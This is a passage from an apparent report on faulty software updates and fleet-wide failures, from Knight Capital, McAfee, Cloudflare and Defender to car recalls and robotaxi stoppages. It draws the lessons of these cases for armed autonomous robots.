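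These proportions come from bug reports on open-source data systems, mostly found by searching for the word "upgrade". They may not hold for weapons or robots, and they do not show how often upgrades fail. Many of the failures were easier to notice than Knight's, since 34 of the 123 brought down an entire group of computers. An old machine that cannot read a new message will often crash or report an error, but Knight's eighth server could read the flag and acted on its old meaning.

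Zhang and colleagues add that rollback may not be enough when an upgrade damages stored data, because restoring the old program does not repair the data. Dropbox lost data in a 2014 upgrade and took about two days to fully restore service. Knight's rollback failed for a different reason, but in both cases the conditions the old software depended on had changed.

Similar problems could occur inside a single robot, whose planning software gives instructions to separate components for movement or grasping. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a paper on upgrading such components, warns that the planner may call a new version based on outdated assumptions. It also describes upgrades after which the robot can no longer return to the old version or halt safely. A maker could test each component thoroughly and still miss either problem if it never tested the combination.

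A large fleet will probably be running different software versions much of the time. If each machine has an independent 1 percent chance of missing an update, the chance that at least one of eight servers misses it is about 8 percent. Among 1,000 patrol robots, about ten will miss it on average, and the chance that all of them receive it is less than one in 20,000. The operator would need to have each robot report its version before sending any order whose meaning the update had changed, and would need a plan for robots that did not respond.

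### A monitor that could not block orders

Senior staff at Knight noticed the problem almost immediately. When the market opened, they saw a large volume of positions building up in an account for trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. The exposure time was long mainly because people could not find the cause and did not disconnect the system.

The account, known as the 33 Account, collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which program was responsible. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent orders. If the $6.65 billion in positions built up at a steady rate, the account passed its limit within the first second.

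Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, displayed positions after trades were made. It could not block an order and did not raise automatic alerts. It did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and on August 1 some of its figures were wrong.

Knight had controls on orders before they reached SMARS, but the fault was inside SMARS, and the firm had no adequate check on the orders that came out. A program that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it could have detected the mismatch early. One control limited the price of child orders, but it didn't apply to the 212 orders, which customers had sent before the market opened.

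The SEC also found that Knight's technology staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and that SMARS had no procedure for halting when it behaved abnormally. Scharre makes a stronger claim in *Army of None*, writing that there was no way to stop the software because its developers had neglected to install a kill switch. Knight knew how to build automatic shutdowns, because it used them for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

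Knight had also had a warning in October 2011. After a weekend disaster recovery test, one of its trading desks kept using the test data to quote prices on Monday. The error cost nearly $7.5 million, about one-sixtieth of the August 2012 loss. Knight added safeguards to that desk's system but did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### What regulators required before and after

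The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. It adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to block erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset financial limit. The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

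In 2011, Knight's compliance department checked that existing controls worked as intended and concluded that the firm met the rule, but it did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is weaker than certifying that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying full compliance.

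Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3 percent of its losses from the accident, and to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. In its order, the agency concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident.

The accident also sped up work on a broader rule. *How the Knight Algo-Glitch Might Impact You* (2012) reported within days that the SEC was hurrying a proposal to make exchanges and other market centres maintain reliable systems. At the agency's public discussion of trading technology that October, Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, said that engineers "cannot build an unsinkable ship and cannot build unfailable software".

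The result was the SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014), usually called Regulation SCI. It requires stock exchanges, clearing agencies, large alternative trading systems and the organisations that distribute market data to keep their systems reliable, test their backup plans, correct failures and report them to the SEC. They must also send the SEC quarterly reports on important system changes and have qualified, objective people review their systems every year.

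Knight's accident helped bring about Regulation SCI, but the regulation does not cover brokers like Knight. The SEC left out brokers with large automated systems (Regulation Tomorrow, 2014), though its chair told staff to recommend whether they should have a similar rule (Gibson Dunn, 2014). In April 2023, the agency proposed extending Regulation SCI to more of the market's key participants (LexBlog, *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules*, 2025). It withdrew the proposal on June 12, 2025. Any further attempt must start again with a new proposal and public comment (Swan and Appelman, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*, 2025). The market access rule still applies to brokers like Knight.

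### From trades to shots

In his book, Scharre compares Knight's software to a runaway gun. The accident is the clearest precedent in civilian computing for armed machines that keep acting after something goes wrong. The software had legitimate access to the market, so exchanges accepted its orders. Each trade looked ordinary, and people who could see the trades adding up had no quick way to stop them.

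An army could make the same series of mistakes. Suppose a signal once made sentry robots fire on anything that crossed a line, and a new version of their software uses the same signal to make them report the crossing instead. A robot that had missed the update would still shoot. If headquarters blamed the new software and restored the old version across the fleet, every robot that received the signal would fire on anything that crossed the line.

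Knight had eight servers, all under its own control. An army might have thousands of machines spread over a wide area, and some might be out of contact when headquarters found the right fix. Knight also lost only money, much of which investors could replace within days, whereas deaths caused by a faulty weapon can't be undone.

The stock market also had safeguards outside the firm. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, said in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012) that recently adopted circuit breakers had limited the effects by halting trading in some stocks whose prices moved sharply. Regulators had introduced them after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down nearly 10 percent within minutes. Scharre observes that war has no outside authority to call a pause, so armies would have to build their own safeguards.

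An armed robot is easier to contain than trading software in one respect, though, because it has to stop shooting when it runs out of ammunition. Knight's program could complete 19,000 trades for one customer order because it had no physical limit. If the robots run out of ammunition before anyone can reach them, the harm will depend more on how many robots have the fault than on how long it lasts.

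## Security updates that treated legitimate files and users as threats

On April 21, 2010, the American security company McAfee sent its customers a new list of known viruses, and its antivirus program began removing a healthy part of Windows from their computers. As at Knight, the software kept running but did the wrong thing. The computers then stopped working, so a wrong-action failure in one program became a stop failure for the whole machine. In 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, caused some of those sites to turn away real visitors as bots.

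### How a virus signature disabled Windows

An antivirus program detects threats by their signatures, patterns typical of known malicious programs. McAfee collected its signatures in a numbered definition file, called a DAT, and released a new one almost every day. Each DAT was a configuration update, like CrowdStrike's Channel File 291.

File 5958 contained a new signature for a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. A McAfee spokesperson quoted in Prince's (2010) *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* said the virus attacked critical Windows system files and buried itself deep in memory. The signature therefore had to detect the infection without matching healthy system files, but it matched one named svchost.exe. Windows uses this file to run many background services, including networking, printing and USB connections, according to BetaNews' *One very false positive*.

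On an affected computer, the following happened:

1. The scanner compared svchost.exe with its signatures and found a match for Wecorl.
2. The scanner automatically blocked access to the file, moved it to quarantine or deleted it.
3. Windows lost the services that depended on the file, including its network connection.
4. The computer restarted, ran into the same problem and restarted again.

Nobody had to approve the second step. Antivirus programs commonly work this way because a real virus could do damage while the program waited for a person to answer. But it also means that the program acts on a wrong label before anyone can check it. McAfee's customers already knew of the risk. When an earlier definition file, number 4715, flagged legitimate programs, a reader quoted in SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee 4715 DAT False Positive Deletion Reports Follow-up* warned that a scanner set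 to quarantine or delete "will do more damage than a real virus would".

### A test setup changed for one customer

McAfee's spokesperson first said the update had passed the company's quality testing. The next day Barry McPherson, the executive in charge of customer support, explained that a recent change to the test environment had let the faulty file through (ITBusiness.ca).

A fuller explanation comes second-hand from an IT worker who attended a question-and-answer session with a McAfee engineer a month later. According to *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010), an employee with about 15 years at McAfee was working on a project for a government defence customer and changed the test environment to match that customer's computers. Nobody restored the standard setup afterwards. The changed environment hid the false match on Windows XP Service Pack 3, the version on which svchost.exe triggered the signature.

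Service Pack 3 was the newest version of Windows XP, and an analyst at the research firm Gartner estimated that it ran on half of all business computers. Testing the update on a single ordinary office computer with the right settings would probably have revealed the fault within minutes.

Not every computer with Service Pack 3 failed, because the settings also mattered. McAfee said that companies escaped if they had left "Scan Processes on Enable" switched off, as it was by default. If that is right, most of the affected customers had chosen more thorough scanning. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, also mentioned scattered reports of trouble on other versions of Windows in particular configurations.

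### How many computers failed

McAfee never published a count of the damaged machines. McPherson first wrote that the incident had affected less than half of one percent of the company's business accounts. CRN's *McAfee Revises Statement On Affected Users In Antivirus Update Flap* reported that he changed this to "a small percentage" after customers and journalists objected.

Even if the first figure was correct, it counted accounts rather than computers, and one account can cover a huge organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update* mentions American reports that one multinational had 50,000 computers restarting. In comments on McPherson's post, one customer estimated that the fault had hit more than 400 of 850 users, and another said an organisation of 30,000 people had lost its network for a day.

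The Associated Press estimated from online postings that the update had affected at least thousands of computers and possibly hundreds of thousands (eSchool News' *McAfee antivirus program freezes school computers*, 2010). If the report about the multinational is accurate, the lower figure is far too low.

### Hospitals, patrol cars and an emergency call centre

McAfee released the file at 9 a.m. Eastern time, as offices were opening. By about 11 a.m., nearly a third of the computers at the University of Michigan's health system and medical school had gone down, according to *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System* (Reed, 2010). The University of Kentucky's hospital found the problem on about 40 percent of its computers, and staff worked on paper for most of the day.

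Accounts from Rhode Island differ slightly. CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem* reported that about a third of the state's hospitals stopped treating emergency patients without traumas. The Press Herald's version mentions only Rhode Island Hospital, the state's largest, which sent such patients elsewhere. The hospital's spokeswoman said care continued without interruption using backup procedures. Both accounts report that some planned operations were postponed.

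Kentucky's state police also had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars while technicians worked on the problem, and police and fire departments in Lexington reported trouble. Officers can still patrol without a computer in the car, but a patrol robot with the same fault would have nobody on board to take over.

The most detailed account from an emergency service comes from northwest Iowa, where officials were rehearsing their response to a bioterrorist attack on a concert. *How McAfee turned a Disaster Exercise Into a REAL Learning Experience* (Hale, 2010) describes a 911 operator whose computer quit while she was taking the first practice call. The other computers in the call centre then began to shut down. Some people at the exercise thought an organiser had added the shutdowns to the scenario.

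The centre shared its network with the city and county governments, and police, fire and finance staff soon called to report the same trouble. The technicians suspected a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and began an emergency shutdown of all equipment on the network. They took about an hour to find that McAfee's update was responsible.

Their mistaken diagnosis led to a shutdown that must have cut off people whose computers still worked, but it may also have saved some machines, since a computer that is off cannot download an update. The exercise went ahead because the county's emergency medical director took over dispatch by radio. The team moved about 120 pretend victims to hospitals and finished at 11 a.m.

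### Repairing machines that had lost their network

Large organisations used McAfee's ePolicy Orchestrator to send definition files to all their computers from one place. Bruneau reported that this central control seemed to have spread the bad file faster. The organisations could not then use it to repair the broken computers, because those computers had lost their network connections.

A quick rollback protected only the machines that the file had not yet damaged. Georgia Tech learned of the problem at 9:15 a.m. and rolled back to an earlier definition file at 10:00, but by then the fault had affected more than 500 of the university's centrally managed machines. Technicians at many organisations had to repair computers in person, one at a time. McAfee released a repair tool and told customers to carry it to each machine on portable media, but some machines could not read a USB stick because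 USB connections also depended on svchost.exe.

McAfee said it had quickly removed the file from its download servers. But according to Jason, the engineer at the later session said McAfee had lacked a fast way to withdraw a bad file, because it copied each one to many servers and had no central source to switch off.

Some customers had protected themselves with their own staged rollouts. One administrator who commented on Bruneau's notice said his organisation sent each new file to an evaluation group first, and that this had worked well. McAfee now recommended doing the same or waiting a while before installing each file. Jason saw a weakness in waiting and asked, "What happens if everybody delays?" If no customer will install a new file first, the maker needs test machines that resemble its customers' machines.

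McAfee promised to test each definition file in three places before release, including on its own office computers, and to add a list of critical system files that the scanner should leave alone. It also hoped to stop sending definition files to machines that do a single job and cannot pick up malware. Daily updates do little to protect these machines, and a bad update can still damage them.

McAfee expected the faulty update to cost it at least one or two cents per share (CRN's *McAfee Q1 Profits Decrease On Delayed Deals, Botched Antivirus Update*). It offered home users a free two-year extension and, in some cases, reimbursement for repairs.

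### How a permission change doubled Cloudflare's bot file

The Cloudflare outage of November 18, 2025, began with a change unrelated to threat detection. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day and called the outage its worst since 2019.

When somebody visits a site that uses Cloudflare, the request passes through Cloudflare's proxy software, which checks it and forwards it to the site. One part of the proxy, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program. Customers can write rules that block requests with a bot-like score.

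The model uses a set of traits, called features, listed in a configuration file. A database query produces a new version of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it across its whole network because bot operators change their methods quickly. CrowdStrike had given a similar reason for sending its detection data to everyone at once.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database permissions so that users could see details of some underlying tables that had been hidden. The query that built the feature file asked for a table's columns by table name but did not specify which database to look in. Once the underlying copy of that table became visible, the query listed its columns too, so the file contained many duplicates and doubled in size.

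The proxy reserved memory for at most 200 features. It normally used about 60, but the faulty file exceeded the limit. Cloudflare does not fully explain how, since doubling 60 features would give only 120.

### One file with two kinds of failure

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, called FL, to a new one, called FL2. The faulty file reached both versions and affected them differently.

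FL2 checked the number of features and detected that the file was too big, but its programmers had not written code to handle that case. The program halted, and visitors saw an error page. FL kept running without an error but could not calculate scores properly, so it gave every request a score of zero. Customers' rules treated a zero as a sign of a bot, and sites that blocked bots began to block real people.

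| Proxy version | Customer's rule | Result for visitors |
|---|---|---|
| FL2 | Any rule, where the traffic depended on Bot Management | Error page |
| FL | Block requests with a bot-like score | Site refused many real people |
| FL | No rule based on the score | No visible effect |

The same file therefore made some machines stop working and others take the wrong action. Cloudflare's chart of server errors during the outage makes the first kind of failure easy to see, but the company did not publish how many people the sites wrongly turned away.

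Mixed versions had also caused trouble at Knight, but only the old version malfunctioned at first, while neither version at Cloudflare handled the file safely. Both Cloudflare versions would probably have kept working if they had rejected the new file and continued with the previous one. Cloudflare has since promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from users, and to add more switches that can turn off a feature across its network.

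Customers who realised that the wrong scores were causing a rule to block real people may also have had no easy way to switch it off. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel for much of the outage, because the login page relied on Turnstile, another Cloudflare service that had failed. An army could be locked out in the same way if the system that identifies authorised operators depended on the software that had failed.

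### Why Cloudflare suspected an attack

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in customers' traffic, and a person began investigating a minute later. Staff at first suspected that somebody was deliberately overloading the network with traffic.

They had reasonable grounds, because the network kept recovering and then failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare sent out a new feature file every five minutes. Engineers were applying the permission change to the database gradually, so each file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. Once the change had reached the whole database, every file was bad and the failures became constant.

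Cloudflare's public status page also went down at about the same time, by coincidence. Because the company hosts that page entirely outside its own network, the two failures together looked like an attack on both. Cloudflare had also recently faced a series of very large attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices, and staff worried in an internal chat that these were continuing.

The gradual database change was a kind of staged rollout, and it made the fault harder to diagnose. The rollout limited how much of the database had the new permissions but not where the resulting file went. For a staged rollout to work, engineers also have to stage whatever the changed system sends to other systems.

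By 13:37, a little over two hours after the first errors, staff were confident that the feature file was the trigger. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had deployed a good one across the network by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare's timeline does not show how much of this delay came from staff suspecting an attack.

### Microsoft Defender's false alarms in 2026

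Updates to security products still cause this kind of error. On April 30, 2026, Microsoft released new signatures for Defender, the security program built into Windows. Defender began to flag certificates from DigiCert as a Trojan horse. DigiCert is a company that vouches for the identity of websites and software makers. In some cases, Defender removed the certificates from Windows's store of trusted certificates, according to Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*.

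DigiCert's statement, Hanspal's *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* (2026), said Microsoft had confirmed an error in its detection logic and released a correction by May 4. Notebookcheck reported that computers got their certificates back if they installed the correction automatically. Administrators who restricted updates had to check for themselves. Unlike the computers in 2010, these machines could still receive a repair over the network.

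Tech Newsday's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert root certificates as malware in false positive* (2026) reported that some users took the alert as a sign of a break-in and reinstalled their operating systems. This was unnecessary and much more drastic than restoring a certificate.

A second error followed in September. Defender's Safe Links feature, which checks web addresses before people open them, classified ordinary Google links as malware and blocked them (WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt*, 2026).

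In each of these cases, an alarm about an attack was a symptom of the fault. If an automated security force's robots suddenly reported hundreds of intruders, a commander would have to decide whether the intruders were real or a new recognition file was wrong. A commander who suspected an enemy hacker might isolate the robots, which could stop a bad update from spreading but could also block the correction.

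### Limiting what a wrong label can do

Cloudflare's old proxy gave every visitor the same wrong bot score, but this caused harm only where customers had authorized the system to act on it. Sites that used the score to block bots shut out real people, while sites whose rules didn't use it were unaffected.

A designer can reduce that authority in several ways, but each weakens the protection somewhat. A scanner that only raises alerts does no damage when it is wrong, but it lets a real virus run until somebody responds. McAfee's list of off-limits system files would have saved svchost.exe, but a virus that infected one of those files might then survive, and Wecorl was supposed to be such a virus. A scanner could also pause for human review when thousands of computers report the same infection within minutes, but a fast-spreading worm would produce the same pattern and could keep spreading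 during the pause.

An army would face the same choices with a file its drones used to recognise enemy vehicles. Suppose a faulty version labelled farm tractors as missile launchers. If the drones could only report targets, operators would see an implausible number of launchers and might guess the cause. If the drones could fire without approval, they could destroy many tractors before anyone compared the reports. Limiting the number of attacks per hour would contain the error but could also hold the drones back during a real assault.

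Most of the damage in the computer cases was reversible. Technicians could copy svchost.exe back from another machine or a Windows disc, and BetaNews expected users to lose a few days of working time but probably not the work itself. Someone blocked from a website at noon could load the page that evening. A robot that wrongly detains someone can release them, although they will have lost the hours and may have been injured, but it cannot undo a shooting.

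## Updates to cars, and driverless taxis that stopped together

Carmakers now send software to cars on the road much as McAfee sent virus lists to office computers. A mistake in a car's software can hurt somebody within seconds, because the car is heavy and may be moving fast. Tesla, Volvo and Jeep each sent out an update with such a mistake between 2021 and 2025. Driverless taxis have also failed in groups without any known faulty update. In San Francisco and apparently in Wuhan, many stopped together because they followed the same cautious rule when something they relied on failed.

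An over-the-air update reaches a car through a mobile network or the owner's home wifi. A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called control modules, which run the brakes, motor, cameras and screens. These modules exchange messages, and one update may change the software on several of them. Depending on the maker, the owner may have to approve the installation and leave the car parked until it finishes.

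### The double meaning of "recall"

When a carmaker finds a safety defect, American law requires it to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tell the owners and repair the cars for free. This is a recall even if an over-the-air update fixes the car overnight in its owner's garage, without a visit to a dealer. InsideEVs quoted NHTSA's position that a maker who sends such an update to fix a safety defect must also file a recall notice.

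In most software recalls, the update fixes a fault the car already had. In a few, an earlier update caused the fault and the maker had to send another to remove it. Headlines use "recall" for both, so the number of software recalls is a poor guide to how often updates go wrong. The Part 573 reports that makers file with NHTSA are more useful because they describe the defect and usually include its origin.

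### Teslas that braked for no reason

Late on Saturday, October 23, 2021, Tesla sent a software update, known to drivers as 10.3, to owners with early access to Full Self-Driving (Beta), a test version of its driver-assistance system. Despite the name, a person had to sit at the wheel and supervise. By the next morning, owners were reporting false collision warnings and unnecessary braking.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) traces the fault to a break in communication between two chips in the car. The break occurred when the car woke from Sentry Mode, in which a parked Tesla monitors its surroundings, or from Summon Standby Mode, in which it stays ready for its owner to summon it. One of the chips sleeps in these modes to save power. After it woke, its video-analysis neural networks ran less consistently than they should have, and could calculate negative speeds for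 other vehicles. The software presumably treated a vehicle with a negative speed as coming towards the Tesla, so it warned the driver or braked.

A tester who drove a car without first leaving it in one of those modes would have noticed nothing wrong. Similarly, CrowdStrike's tests missed the 21st field because none of them created the condition that set off the fault.

Tesla responded within hours. It cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others it restored an earlier version, switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, or did both. By Sunday evening its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a fix, which they tested overnight and began sending out on Monday morning. Switching off emergency braking removed the hazard, but it also left some drivers without automatic help for about a day if they failed to notice a real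 obstacle.

When Tesla first reported the recall to NHTSA on October 29, it counted 11,704 cars, and all but 17 already had the corrected software. It later raised the count to 11,728 and said every car had the correction by November 12. It planned to mail letters to owners on December 28.

Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. Every car had the faulty software, but Tesla received 39 customer reports that were or may have been related to the fault, about one for every 300 cars. Some owners probably didn't drive that Sunday, and others may have noticed something odd but not reported it.

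The early-access group served as the first stage of a staged rollout and kept the fault from reaching Tesla's other customers. But owners reported the fault so rarely that a very small first stage could have missed it. If Tesla had started with 100 cars and owners had reported trouble at the same rate, there would have been roughly a 70 percent chance of receiving no reports in those two days. CrowdStrike's crash happened far more consistently, so a much smaller group would have revealed it.

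### A camera repair that disabled some Volvos' brakes

On April 30, 2025, Volvo decided to recall 413,151 cars in the United States because the rear-view camera sometimes showed no picture when the driver reversed. According to Volvo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-282* (2025), the first complaint dated from April 2021, and the company knew of no crashes or injuries. Volvo told its dealers in a notice that the repair was software version 3.5.14.

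Some of the cars that received this version could lose their brakes on a long hill. Electric cars and plug-in hybrids can slow down by using the motor as a generator. In the hybrids' "B" mode and the electric models' One Pedal Drive, this slows the car enough that a driver may go down a hill without touching the brake pedal, but the hydraulic brakes are supposed to remain ready. After an affected car had coasted downhill for about 100 seconds, pressing the pedal could produce no braking at all.

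Good evidence suggests that the update introduced this fault. Volvo traced the problem to version 3.5.14, released on April 25, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), filed on June 12. Volvo amended the report twelve days later and blamed a faulty change to the brake control module's software. NHTSA also said that the defect came from the over-the-air repair for the camera recall.

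According to Volvo's instructions to its workshops, the only vulnerable cars were hybrids and electric cars from the 2025 and 2026 model years, plus some older ones whose brake module a workshop had replaced. Testing an older hybrid with its original module would presumably have found nothing, even on a long hill. Volvo first counted 14,014 affected cars in the United States, then reduced the figure to 11,469, about 3 percent of the number in the camera recall.

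The repair took much longer than Tesla's. Volvo received the first report of the symptom on May 13 but didn't reproduce it in its own tests until June 11. It warned customers the next day and launched the recall with a software repair on June 16. When Volvo first notified its dealers about the brakes, it told them that the corrected software would come later and not to deliver affected cars until then.

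On July 15, about 1,000 cars, roughly 9 percent, still lacked the repair. NHTSA issued an urgent public warning and told owners to install the update if the car's display showed it was ready, or to call a dealer if not. The agency didn't explain the delay. Some cars were probably parked out of signal range, and some owners probably ignored the message. Tesla's owners had volunteered to try unfinished software, so they were probably quicker than most to accept a new version.

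The Volvo fleet was exposed for at least nine weeks, counting from the first report on May 13 to the July figure. Drivers who had heard about the problem could protect themselves sooner by turning off "B" mode or One Pedal Drive. Volvo knew of three accidents and no injuries. NHTSA described one incident, caught on video, as serious.

The McAfee antivirus fault was a wrong-action failure that made whole computers stop, whereas in the Volvos a stop failure in the brakes let the car keep rolling. A military vehicle or heavy patrol robot could fail as the Volvos did, so designers need to ask what the whole machine will do when each of its parts stops working.

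The camera repair didn't last either. Volvo began a new investigation in July 2025 after more complaints, and in December it decided to recall all 413,151 cars again, including those it had already repaired (Volvo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V908*, 2026). It planned to release another version at the end of March 2026.

### Jeeps that lost power on the road

On Friday, October 10, 2025, owners of Jeep's Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrid began installing an update to its infotainment system, according to WardsAuto. *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* (Hurd, 2025) describes it as a routine patch for the telematics system, which connects the car to outside networks. Some of the cars lost power while people were driving them, and one owner could not get out of her neighbourhood, even though neither system powers the wheels.

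The telematics module exchanges messages with the hybrid control processor, the computer that manages the car's drive power. According to The Autopian's *Jeep Recalls 24,238 Wranglers After Bricking Them With An OTA Update*, this link supports features such as starting the car from a phone app and planning routes around the remaining electric range. After the update, communication between the two could be incomplete, which could make the processor reset. If it reset while the car was being driven, the car lost drive power without warning.

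FCA US, the American arm of Jeep's parent Stellantis, learned of the fault mostly from customer complaints. By October 14, NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints and telephoned the company, and Canada's regulator had received seven. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) shows that FCA US opened a safety investigation that day, although its own customer and service records of the problem went back to October 10. On October 16, the company decided that the cars had a safety defect. The recall covered 24,238 cars in the United States and about 1,700 in Canada. The company knew of no accidents or injuries.

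Hurd reports that rolling back the update fixed the cars, and that this was safe because the update had not repaired anything critical. FCA US describes its stopgap as a change to "backend policy", which suggests it altered a setting on its own servers. Either way, the company could intervene remotely, whereas many of the computers in the CrowdStrike outage needed a technician. It did so too late for owners who had already had their cars towed to a dealer. The company was still working on a permanent repair when it filed its report on October 17.

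| | Tesla, 2021 | Volvo, 2025 | Jeep, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the update was for | New test version of driver assistance | Rear-view camera | Infotainment and telematics |
| What went wrong | False warnings and needless braking | Brakes could fail after a long downhill coast | Drive power could cut out |
| Cars in the United States | 11,728 | 11,469 | 24,238 |
| First report to first repair or stopgap | Hours | About a month | Within a week |
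| Known harm | None | Three accidents, no injuries | None |

The Volvo and Jeep cases show why it is risky to test a camera or infotainment update less than a change to the brakes. In both, an update with a modest purpose interfered with a system that the driver needed to stay safe. The Autopian lists other bad updates, including some that left Rivian and Lucid cars inoperable. Another, from the satellite radio company SiriusXM, an outside supplier, made the infotainment systems of certain Audis restart repeatedly until Audi changed the software in its cars.

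All three recalls involved cars with people at the wheel. A Tesla driver could see that the road was clear, and a Jeep driver who lost power could try to steer to the side. Drivers also reported the problems to the makers, often within a day. An armed robot that patrols alone has no one on board to respond to a fault or report it, so its operator would need instruments that detect odd behaviour as reliably as drivers do.

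### The Wuhan taxis

Passengers could do very little when driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. The cars were run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, and had nobody in the driver's seat. Police began to receive reports at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next morning, the police said in a statement that they suspected a system failure. They said passengers had got out safely, no one was hurt and an investigation was continuing.

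The police statement, as news outlets reported it, gave no number of cars. Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic officer said in a video that the failure had affected at least 100. A hundred days later, the Chinese news site Ifeng put the number at about 80 to 100 (*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, 2026). The OECD's incident database entry, *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026), says more than 100, but an AI program wrote its summary, probably from press reports. "Around 100" is a fair description, but it rests largely on one officer's estimate.

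Many of the cars stopped on the city's ring roads, which are among its busiest. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions online videos in which other vehicles had rear-ended stopped taxis. Ifeng also reports several such collisions.

One passenger's car stopped just after a turn, and a message on the screen told him to keep his seat belt on and that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the emergency button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault, let him leave and refunded him (FintecDaily, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*, 2026). Another passenger said that the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and that he called the company's hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered (Ifeng, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026). A third was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until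 traffic police arrived.

The car doors did open, but Reuters reported that the officer in the video said some passengers hesitated to get out. That is understandable if a car has stopped in a live lane at night, where stepping outside is dangerous.

The cause of the stoppage has not been officially confirmed. Ifeng's July 9 article states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a built-in rule to stop where they were. The agent's remark about a network fault and the large number of cars that stopped on the same evening are consistent with that account but do not prove it. Wuhan's transport bureau said on April 2 that it was investigating and would publish the result. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu still had not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed.

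If Ifeng is right, a service the cars shared failed, and their own software worked as designed. A faulty update to Baidu's servers could still have cut the link, and nothing public rules that out. The American recall system requires carmakers to report a defect within days, so the cause of Tesla's failure was on file less than a week after the faulty release, but no comparable account of the Wuhan failure exists.

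Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan on April 1. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that Chinese authorities also withheld permission for robotaxis for several months after the incident and had restored it by late July. In early August, people could again call an Apollo Go taxi in three of the city's districts. Some users in one district completed trips without trouble, while others in Caidian could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

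The company's service had failed on a smaller scale before. FintecDaily notes that several Apollo Go cars stalled on Wuhan's streets and held up traffic in July 2024, and that a map fault interrupted the service a month later. Apollo Go's terms of service, changed on August 18, 2026, now list network faults and power failures among the known risks that a passenger accepts by ordering a ride.

### The San Francisco power cut

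Robotaxis in San Francisco had stopped for a better-documented reason three months before those in Wuhan. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs a large driverless taxi service there, and its stopped cars added to the traffic jams.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, as California's drivers are supposed to do, but sometimes a car requests confirmation of its interpretation from a human helper. These helpers, whom Waymo calls fleet response agents, normally respond to requests from the car's software rather than steer the car, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

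That Saturday the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but their requests for confirmation came close together. The helpers fell behind, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already full. Waymo had introduced these checks when its service was small. They had worked in minor power cuts, but the company concluded that they didn't suit its current size.

A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose 20 helpers can each answer one question a minute, and the cars normally ask ten questions a minute in total, so nobody waits long. If a power cut raises the rate to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes for an answer. The stopped cars may also block others and cause more questions.

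Waymo then paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park, so that it could bring them back to their depots in groups. It could do this because it was still in contact with them. If Baidu's cars really had lost their link to the cloud, Baidu could not have sent them a similar order.

In its account, Waymo is frank about the backlog but does not say how many cars got stuck or for how long. The figure of 7,000 includes only the successes. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argued that the company should be much more forthcoming about this and other incidents.

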